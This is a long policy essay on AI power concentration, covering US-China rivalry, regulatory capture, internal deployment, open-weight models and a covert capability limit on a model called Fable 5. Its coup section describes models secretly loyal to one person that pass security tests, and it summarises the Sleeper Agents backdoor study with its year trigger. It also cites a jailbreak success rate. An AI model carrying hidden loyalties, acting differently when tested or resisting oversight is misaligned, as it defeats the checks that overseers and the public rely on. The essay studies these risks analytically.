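The rivalry with China is also an argument for making American AI more widely available. Anthropic considers global distribution one of four fronts in the competition, alongside the intelligence of the models, adoption at home and political stability. It worries that Huawei and Alibaba will win over poorer countries with models that are cheap and "good enough".

When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it committed itself both to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and to preventing uses of it that threaten national security. To do both, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that some will end up in China, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. It will therefore probably favour American cloud companies over local ones, which seems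 a poor way to win customers in those countries. The rule also formally ended the Biden administration's January 2025 control on exporting certain model weights, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

In the United States, the rivalry has mostly been an argument for light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing, "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". Some of the government's actions conflict with this position, such as the June directive that took Fable 5 offline. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that every time Washington gains more leverage over American models, open models, particularly Chinese ones, become more attractive because they seem less exposed to its decisions.

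### What the companies told the government

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on an AI Action Plan meant to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The law professor Gilad Abiri examines the largest companies' replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would decide the outcome of a global competition, and Anthropic supported the effort to strengthen "America's dominance".

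The companies used this rivalry to argue for less regulation in some areas and more government involvement in others. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI argued that state rules could weaken national security. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to deploying AI and warned that a shortage of energy might force American developers to move abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic also asked to work more closely with federal agencies, including on tests of powerful models and classified briefings on threats.

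Abiri quotes passages to illustrate an argument against deregulation. The quotations show that all these companies appealed to the rivalry, but not how much of each submission they devoted to it. A systematic study would code every passage in every submission, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did for their 25 texts, and compare large companies with small ones and with groups that had nothing to sell.

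Even that study could not establish whether the companies believed what they wrote, because the administration had asked how to keep America dominant, and anyone who wanted a hearing would naturally mention dominance. What the same people wrote for other audiences provides further evidence. Werner finds a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest in the early writings of Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But Altman was once the foremost proponent of a story in which everybody gains. By 2024 he was presenting AI as a contest between nations and asking for massive investment in infrastructure.

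This change might reflect stronger models, a search for public money, or both. Werner notes that rivalry with China is almost the only argument that gets support from both American parties. Behaviour is better evidence of motive than words, but it doesn't settle the matter here. Anthropic supports chip controls, which hinder its Chinese competitors, and it would want that whether it was worried about democracy or about its sales.

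### Is there a race?

In 2018 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of having one. They worried that the talk could discourage cooperation and help start a race, and that competitors in a real race would cut corners on safety. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) disputes the popular picture of two governments racing to superintelligence and finds little evidence that China's government was pursuing that goal.

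Chinese leaders treat AI as a competition. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called it "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master high-end chips. According to Abiri, China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a planned licensing requirement, apparently to help the industry, but kept security assessments and political controls on content. The official summary of Xi's session, however, stressed practical applications. The Cairo Review describes a state that wants AI used throughout industry, public services and science, and that steers private labs without taking them over, for fear of losing the talent and energy that make them useful. The public evidence supports a race for economic and technological strength much better than a race to superintelligence, though outsiders know little about what Chinese leaders discuss in private and can't rule out a secret superintelligence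 project.

Chinese labs, unlike the state, are plainly trying to build the most capable models. In May Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. A lead that short would be decisive only if a country could turn a better model into power very quickly, and Ding doubts that any country can. He studied more than ten technologies with broad uses and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces. He also finds that China is worse than the United States at spreading new technology. The share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing, for example, is half the American share.

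Hacking may be an exception, because an intelligence agency needs only access to a model and people who know how to use it. By early June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. A one-year lead might therefore matter a great deal for spying but add little to economic or military power as a whole. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

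People who think companies have exaggerated the race still have to deal with the competition that exists. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was ahead, but both countries then built many more missiles. Werner describes a similar spiral in AI. The United States restricted chip exports to China, and China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing began investing heavily in chips years before the American controls, so the controls can't have started the competition.

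They may still have intensified it. The extent matters because Katzke and Futerman's hope that inspections could end the race applies only to a rival that acts mainly out of fear.

### When safety and national advantage become one argument

The Cairo Review agrees with Anthropic that frontier models could be catastrophic in the wrong hands, but objects that the company merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules, which would bind American labs as much as Chinese ones, with the claim that the United States and its leading labs should keep a decisive advantage over China. Once a company makes both claims together, every warning about dangerous AI also becomes a reason to cut China off. Beijing may then conclude that American labs belong to a national security project and that safety standards are a way to exclude Chinese companies. Both governments would draw their labs closer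 without making either country safer.

Anthropic could answer that a national lead helps to make AI safe. When labs are close competitors, they feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also says Chinese labs do less about safety. As of last year, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. With a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

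Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams don't know how far their rivals have got. Extra teams make the outcome worse when capability matters little compared with risk-taking, but better when capability matters more. One theoretical model can't settle the question, but it shows that a larger lead isn't automatically safer. Ding also argues that tighter chip controls will damage the cooperation Anthropic says it wants.

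A lead's value depends largely on how the leader uses it. Anthropic used a little of its own lead for safety when it delayed training its next model by six weeks, a small part of the one or two years it hopes to gain. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested using the American lead to create an international body, similar to the nuclear inspectorate, that might include China.

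One way to separate the two claims is to ask whether a restriction would still make sense if China were an ally. Fable 5's filters against hacking would, because criminals would still want to misuse the model, but the limit on Chinese companies' use of data centres in Malaysia would not. Blocking distillation relates to both claims, because a lab that copies a model can take customers from the model's maker and leave out the safeguards.

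## The objection that exclusive control is itself a catastrophic risk

The arguments from safety, security and national advantage all depend on someone holding the strongest models and keeping them from dangerous people. Some researchers agree that advanced AI is dangerous but think the greatest danger may be whoever holds it. Their worst case is a small group using AI to take permanent control of a country. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential risk, alongside extinction, because humanity could not recover from either.

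### How a few people could seize power

The best-known account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. An ordinary coup needs supporters, above all in the army. Davidson and colleagues argue that with AI more capable than people, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power without such supporters, including in an established democracy.

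A leader could hold on to power by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. If a country's drones obeyed only its president, for example, they would still obey a president who had lost an election and refused to leave.

Someone at an AI company could also hide the loyalty by training a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in every test. If the army then put this model in its robots, the robots would pass their security checks and later carry out a coup. A model that helps train its successors might pass the loyalty on to them, so the culprit might have to plant it only once. The robots wouldn't have to outnumber the army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out of it.

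Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But the trigger was very simple, whereas hidden loyalty to a person would have to work in situations nobody had planned for.

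The last way is exclusive access, where a few people plan strategy, break into computers, design weapons and persuade the public with capabilities that nobody else has. The model needs no special loyalty, because it only has to do what its authorised users ask. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that advises its owner on how to gain power. He argues that defending against AI drones, hacking and propaganda will take comparably powerful AI. He also expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so the leader may pull further ahead.

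A company would find it hard to seize power alone, because it has no army or police and could not hold a capital city for long by hacking computers. Exclusive access therefore seems most dangerous inside a government, or where a company and a government work closely together.

### How replacing people removes refusals

Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the army to close parliament. The president needs generals to pass the order on, officers to plan the operation, soldiers to block the doors and technicians to cut off the broadcasts. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn a journalist. A president who expects this may never give the order.

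Suppose the government gradually gives these jobs to AI, for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed. Each replacement leaves one fewer person who could refuse. The people who remain also lose bargaining power, since a strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work. In the end the president needs only the few people who can instruct the systems.

The fewer people a ruler needs to carry out an order, the less likely refusals are to stop it. In a hypothetical case where each person has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the probability that everyone complies is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) if the order needs 50 people and 59% (0.9⁵) if it needs five. The real figures would be different because people watch what their colleagues do and an army can usually work around one refusal.

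Anthropic's worry that AI could replace a dictator's enforcers applies to democracies too. Amodei's main fear about military AI is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". He also notes that some kinds of repression have been impractical because they take so much work. For example, the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, but it has had no way to sort through the recordings. AI could transcribe them all and estimate each citizen's loyalty.

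One objection is that people often obey terrible orders, and that developers could train AI to refuse them. In June Amodei proposed that autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, and that judges might be able to switch them off. A robot that reliably refused unlawful orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. However, whoever controls the robot's training can remove the refusal from every copy at once, which no general can do to an army of people.

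Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a mild example of how such limits come under pressure. Anthropic kept its ban on mass surveillance of Americans partly because courts could hear the case, but the Pentagon can still buy from a competitor that agrees to its terms.

Nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup, and no government has replaced its army or civil service with AI. It is fairly certain that having fewer human soldiers and officials would mean fewer refusals to follow orders. It is much less certain how soon AI could replace enough of them, or whether legislatures and courts would allow it.

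### Models that only insiders can use

Access is most exclusive when a model never leaves the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment. The users could be the whole staff, one team or just the chief executive. They may get a version with weaker safeguards than the public one.

Few such cases are public. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for weeks before its announcement in April. Both gaps were short and the companies disclosed them afterwards, which is reassuring about those two models. But outsiders are unlikely to hear of a company that kept a model to itself for longer without disclosing it.

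Once a model is public, anyone can test it and compare it with others. But an outsider can't easily find out whether the company has a stronger unreleased model, who may use it, how much computing power they get or what they use it for. Satellite pictures can show the size of a data centre but not what it is running.

Testing models before release doesn't close this gap. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that such testing is standard for products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. An AI model can endanger the public before release, because a spy could steal it, an employee could misuse it or it could cause harm itself. Executive Order 14409 has the same weakness, because its early-access period comes before a release and so doesn't help with a model the company never intends to release.

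The scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* most relevant to exclusive control begins with a company using its models to automate AI research. The models improve faster, the company uses the better models to improve them again, and it gains more and more power without anyone outside noticing. The first step is already happening. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

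The undetected gathering of power is harder to assess because an innocent company would probably be as silent as a guilty one. A lack of evidence does not prove a plot, but it does not prove good conduct either, because the companies decide what evidence there is. The conference paper suggests that they could disclose, among other things, the capabilities of their internal models and how staff use them.

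The safety case supports using a model internally first, since staff may find problems before the public runs into them, but the same practice is a risk under the coup argument. When Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November, it kept them from hackers. But if its staff go on using newer models, the pause also widens the gap between what insiders and everyone else can do.

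### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner's and Belfield's plans would both eventually combine Western frontier AI development in a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with having several projects. Hadshar and Davidson wrote it and later co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works are not independent evidence for the worry they share.

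Aschenbrenner gave the best argument for a single project, which is that developers who aren't racing each other can slow down for safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside a large project can also compete and regulation could slow a race between companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies have reasons to examine their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

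A single Western project could either help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a larger lead and so more time for safety work. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative. China might respond by starting its own central project or blockading Taiwan. American politicians might also find it harder to pause a project they had created to beat China.

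A single project would have fewer systems for spies to attack and more money and government help to defend them. But it would be a more attractive target, so the attacks might come earlier and be more serious. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could also require several companies to meet strict security standards.

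Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that merging the projects would concentrate power. It would remove the competitors who have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The single project would have less reason to sell its best AI to the rest of the world, because it would have no rival to lose customers to. It would also be closer to the government. Officials have limited attention and there is only one president, so a single project would probably get more involvement from senior officials than any one of several projects would.

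A single project could be designed with checks on its power, and many companies could compete to sell access to its models, but its leaders could abandon these arrangements later. A company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, while a single project would do so only as long as its policy required it. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that came close to solving this problem. Their best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad", though they are very uncertain and warn against being confident that it would be good.

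Having more projects can increase or reduce the risk of a coup. If each project's leader is equally likely to attempt one, going from one project to two doubles the expected number of attempts. The total risk then falls only if having a rival more than halves each attempt's chance of success. Two independent companies with similar models might achieve that reduction, because each could expose the other or help to defend the government. They would do little to stop a coup by a president whom they both obey.

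Each additional project is also another chance for somebody to build an AI that no one can control, which may be the strongest reason to want only one. People who worry most about losing control of AI will therefore tend to favor a single project more than people who worry most about coups do.

Sharing a project among countries might reduce dependence on one president. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours such a project, but describes itself as work in progress. The member countries would still have to agree on who could give the AI orders.

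### What company leaders have said

The people who run AI companies have expressed some of the same fears. In his January essay, Amodei listed the actors he worried might use AI to seize power, in order of severity. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with strong AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres. He wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", which he called "somewhat awkward" to say as the chief executive of one.

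Amodei considered AI companies a risk because they control data centres, train the best models, know most about using them and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He said they could, for example, use their products to brainwash their users. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted this passage prominently, but readers of the quotation could easily miss that Amodei ranked the companies below all three kinds of government. He thought they lacked the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

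In June, Amodei wrote that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully "to either governments or companies". He compared the danger to the East India Company, a trading firm that took on many of the powers of a state. These statements deserve some credit, since executives rarely describe their own industry as a threat. But Anthropic gives up little by making them, and a reputation for candour may help it keep the power it is warning about. The statements show that a well-informed insider takes the danger seriously, but not how likely it is.

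In 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating over turning their non-profit into a company, they argued in private about who would control it. Elon Musk wanted to run the company, and on 13 September he proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence to fall quickly to about 25%. A week later Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him and Sam Altman that this structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him.

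They reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create one, and argued that it therefore made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also had doubts about Altman, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising the question of control earlier. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

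ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that the emails came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) then published a fuller set to support its side. The company had an interest in making Musk look power-hungry, but it also published the criticism of Altman, and the emails were written at the time, so they are evidence of what the founders thought.

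They also show that fear of exclusive control can lead to more of it. The founders worried about DeepMind, so they built a competitor, and within two years they were worried about which of them would control it. The competition has so far prevented any one company from having frontier AI to itself, but it has also put several people in a position that the founders thought was too dangerous for any one of them to hold.

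### Many possible attackers or a few possible dictators

The strongest reply to the coup argument is that wide access would give far more people the means to commit mass murder. Amodei observes that causing a disaster takes both motive and ability, and that the two rarely go together. Someone who could make and release a plague is probably a disciplined biologist with a good career to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill thousands of people but can't get through the laboratory work. An AI that guided the loner through every step would supply the missing ability, and then one such person among many millions would be enough to cause a disaster.

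By mid-2025, according to Anthropic's measurements, its models might already have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to a biological attack. Other barriers are also weak. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He takes most seriously the objection that few people may want to use such help, because a biological attack takes months of patience and may infect the attacker. He considers this reluctance "very flimsy protection" because it has to fail only once.

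Amodei nevertheless thinks the misuse of AI to seize power is probably the more worrying danger. His essay is unusual because it contains both one of the best arguments for restricting access and a warning about the people who would restrict it.

| | Misuse by many | Seizure of power by a few |
|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | Any of millions of users | A handful of leaders and insiders |
| Damage each could do | Up to millions of deaths, in the worst case | Lasting control of a country, or more |
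| What people have observed | Large cyberattacks carried out with AI, and models that help with parts of weapons work | Companies using models before the public can, and founders who feared each other's control |
| What is still argument | An AI-assisted attack that kills millions | AI replacing the people whom a coup needs |

Limiting how many people can use a model can reduce the expected deaths from its misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people can use a model, that each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of carrying out an attack with it, and that each attack kills a million people. The model would then cause an expected 100,000 deaths a year. Restricting it to 10,000 equally dangerous users would reduce that to 10.

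But suppose the restriction also makes a permanent dictatorship more likely, and that such a dictatorship would be as bad as 100 million deaths. The restriction is then worth it only if it raises the risk of dictatorship by less than about 0.1 percentage points a year, because 0.1% of 100 million is 100,000. If a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as the death of all eight billion people alive, the limit falls to about one in 80,000 a year.

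Nobody can measure these probabilities, and reasonable people will disagree about how bad a dictatorship would be. But the calculation shows that comparing the number of dangerous users on each side isn't enough. It also shows why safeguards matter to both sides. If filters on the public model stopped 99% of attacks, the toll of wide access would fall to 1,000 a year, and restricting access would justify only a hundredth as much extra risk of dictatorship.

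Reducing one of the two dangers doesn't always increase the other. Publishing a model's weights could help a citizen resist a coup, but it could also help a lone attacker with a virus. By contrast, telling the public who inside a company can use its strongest model, and for what, would make a secret seizure of power harder without helping the attacker.

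## The objection that restrictions protect incumbents and wide access is safer

Other critics of exclusive control worry less about coups than about competition. They argue that when companies warn of danger, the resulting rules and restrictions protect those companies by keeping competitors out. Many of them also believe that wide access to AI, together with better defences, would make people safer than restriction does. Either claim could be true without the other. A restriction might prevent attacks while also enriching a leading company, and wide access might be dangerous even if companies had designed every restriction so far to hurt their rivals.

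### Who accuses the companies of capture

David Sacks makes the best-known version of the charge. In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. On this account, Anthropic frightens governments into passing strict rules that are easier for a rich company to follow than for a startup. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, predicted that a regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval, and said that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

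Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue after they are injured. That might work for ordinary harms, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of danger has helped companies escape the strict standards that already apply to dangerous machinery, whereas Sacks thinks it produces too many rules. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that experts should measure a risk, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100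 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life.

No legislature has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap, using a supposed arms race with China and speculative extinction risks to justify rushing unreliable models into military use. They want democratic institutions to set the limits and military AI to meet the same standards as other safety-critical systems.

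Their argument fits hurried military adoption better than restricted release, since a company that withholds a model is not hurrying anyone to use it. But their question about who sets the limit applies to both. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons to be "low, but higher than for any previous model", and then decided for itself that this was low enough.

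Developers of open models also object to the restrictions, which affect their own work. Nathan Lambert, who until recently led open-model work at the research institute AI2, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic had mixed reasonable safety policies with "market entrenchment tactics". Lambert doubts that such a powerful technology can stay under one company's control. He expects governments either to take it over or to want it open, and he thinks openness is much safer.

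A critic can also want regulation but distrust the people proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the competition.

People who agree that Anthropic exploits fear may agree on little else. Sacks would respond with fewer rules, Khlaaf and Myers West with stricter ones, and Lambert with more open models.

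### What policy experts mean by capture

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues asked 17 experts on US AI policy what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, control over information in nine, and the industry's social status and its influence on the media in seven each.

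The experts were mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. This is closer to Khlaaf and Myers West's concern than to Sacks's picture of a company asking for overly strict rules. Seventeen interviews can show how informed people think influence works, but not how often it succeeds.

By the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading companies were openly asking for regulation. Axios reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases, modelled on the aviation regulator, while Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Sam Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States. All three companies have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, which most startups and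 open-source developers lack. This is good evidence that regulation could help the leaders, whatever their motives.

Kahn accepts that large firms cope better with rules, but points out that San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety laws, and that diners are better off with those laws. The comparison is a little generous to regulators, because there are only a few frontier developers and driving one out would matter far more than closing a restaurant. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested.

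### Exempting small developers

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help their smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most capable models.

In October, Sacks argued that such exemptions could gradually lose their effect, while criticising a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected the bill to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

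A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10²⁵ calculations would then take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. The computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. The threshold would therefore cover developers who spend around one per cent as much as the leaders, and more of them each year as computing gets cheaper.

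But this problem comes from using a fixed number, and legislators could raise it regularly or add a revenue test. If Anthropic opposed such changes, that would be much better evidence of capture than the draft is.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it told users that they would see a notice whenever its filters passed a request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed another safeguard, which users would not see, for requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or training infrastructure.

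Willison (2026) quotes the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 itself would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make its answers worse, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. (Some later accounts, including one from the Stimson Center, a US think tank, wrongly describe the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation.)

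Researchers were furious about Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5's capabilities. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

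Anthropic backed down within about two days. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and began sending the flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, so Anthropic could launch sooner and wrongly flag fewer requests. False alarms were a problem with the visible filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade that week.

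Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred it to drop entirely.

The episode supports the capture charge in one important respect. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company cited enforcing this rule as one reason for the safeguard. A heading in the revised card labels the original measures "competitive use safeguards".

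The restriction also only loosely fits its stated safety purpose. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers who might lack "commensurate safeguards". But the filter responds to the subject of a request, so it treats careful and reckless developers the same. For biology, Anthropic was setting up a programme to give vetted users fuller access. A similar programme for AI developers with good safeguards would have addressed its worry better.

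None of this shows that the worry was a pretext. Anthropic had described it in a risk report in February, four months before the launch, and a company determined to deceive its users would hardly have published the policy. The episode is also weak evidence about the other filters. Even Lambert thought Anthropic was being consistent when it openly restricted help with hacking and biology.

Konwinski thinks the real problem was that Anthropic assumed "the decision was theirs to make". This seems right, and would be right even if the decision had been good. Users protested and got the secrecy reversed, but they could protest only because the company had told them about it.

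### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

Many critics would put more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting a model like Mythos can work only briefly, because other developers will soon match it. Meanwhile, officials and companies spend time and money controlling access when they could be repairing software. The administration tightened access to models this year while proposing to cut CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million.

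Stimson recommends faster patching and more resources where they are needed. It also suggests detecting attacks by their behaviour, which could catch intruders who use previously unknown flaws. It favours open models, partly because many people can examine them for faults and because countries that saw Washington withdraw Fable 5 may otherwise turn to Chinese AI. But it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind.

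Stimson argues persuasively that patching has been neglected, but it doesn't show that restricting access caused the neglect. Limiting access to a model requires little from the government, and the June executive order included measures for both access and cyber defence. The proposed cuts to CISA may have been unrelated to Mythos.

Restriction and resilience also make each other more useful, because defenders who patch faster can fix more flaws in the extra time that restriction gives them. Four extra weeks allow defenders to fix another 400 flaws if they patch 100 a week, or another 3,200 if they patch 800 a week. A government that thinks restriction worthwhile therefore has more reason to pay for patching.

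Slow patching is also a problem for wide access, because attackers who get the model early will find most of the flaws still open.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change, even though they expect AI to improve quickly and transform society. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to reform institutions to strengthen it. If they are right, society has more time to adapt than the models' progress suggests. But attackers may adapt faster than defenders. A criminal gang can try a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital can take years to replace old software.

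Konwinski proposes a research commons where academics and other independent scientists would have enough computing power and access to advanced models to work at the frontier without joining a closed lab. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not want "openness at all costs", but he argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

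That is a good reason to let more people study dangerous models, but aviation learned many of its lessons from crashes, and some mistakes with AI might be too severe to learn from. The commons would also need its own gatekeepers to decide who could join and which results were safe to publish, though it would spread those decisions among more people. Konwinski acknowledges that it could not match the budgets of the largest labs, and it might depend on them for access to their best models.

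### The open-weight letter

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of distillation. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. More soon joined, bringing the total to 77 by PPC Land's count.

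They argued that open models let startups and universities build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They admitted that nobody can control weights after release or easily trace modified versions, but they thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to treat distillation as a normal technique except when it is unlawful.

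Most of the signers had something to gain. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware for running open models. Mistral and Arcee AI develop these models, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fund startups that could use them cheaply. Perplexity, which Konwinski co-founded, also signed. Google and OpenAI joined late, although their businesses depend on closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three companies share. Signing required little of Google and OpenAI, though, since the letter did not commit anyone to releasing weights.

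Anthropic also had an interest. That same month Sacks said the company "doesn’t want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He argued that treating Chinese models as stolen goods would hurt American companies such as Cursor, which had built on an earlier Kimi model. Sacks is a technology investor, so almost everyone in this dispute had money at stake.

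A developer's warning deserves less trust if the developer stands to gain from restrictions, but that interest doesn't make its arguments any worse. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and that its developer would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't. The warning should raise the estimate only to 39%. If the developer would issue the same warning either way, the estimate should stay at 30%. The warning isn't a reason to think the model is safe in either case. Outsiders can also check some of a company's reasons for themselves, such as how long maintainers take to patch a flaw, without trusting the company.

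### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or hostile governments. A ban would protect American AI companies from competition, he admitted, but he said this had never been his goal. His opposition deserves some weight because a ban would probably have helped Anthropic.

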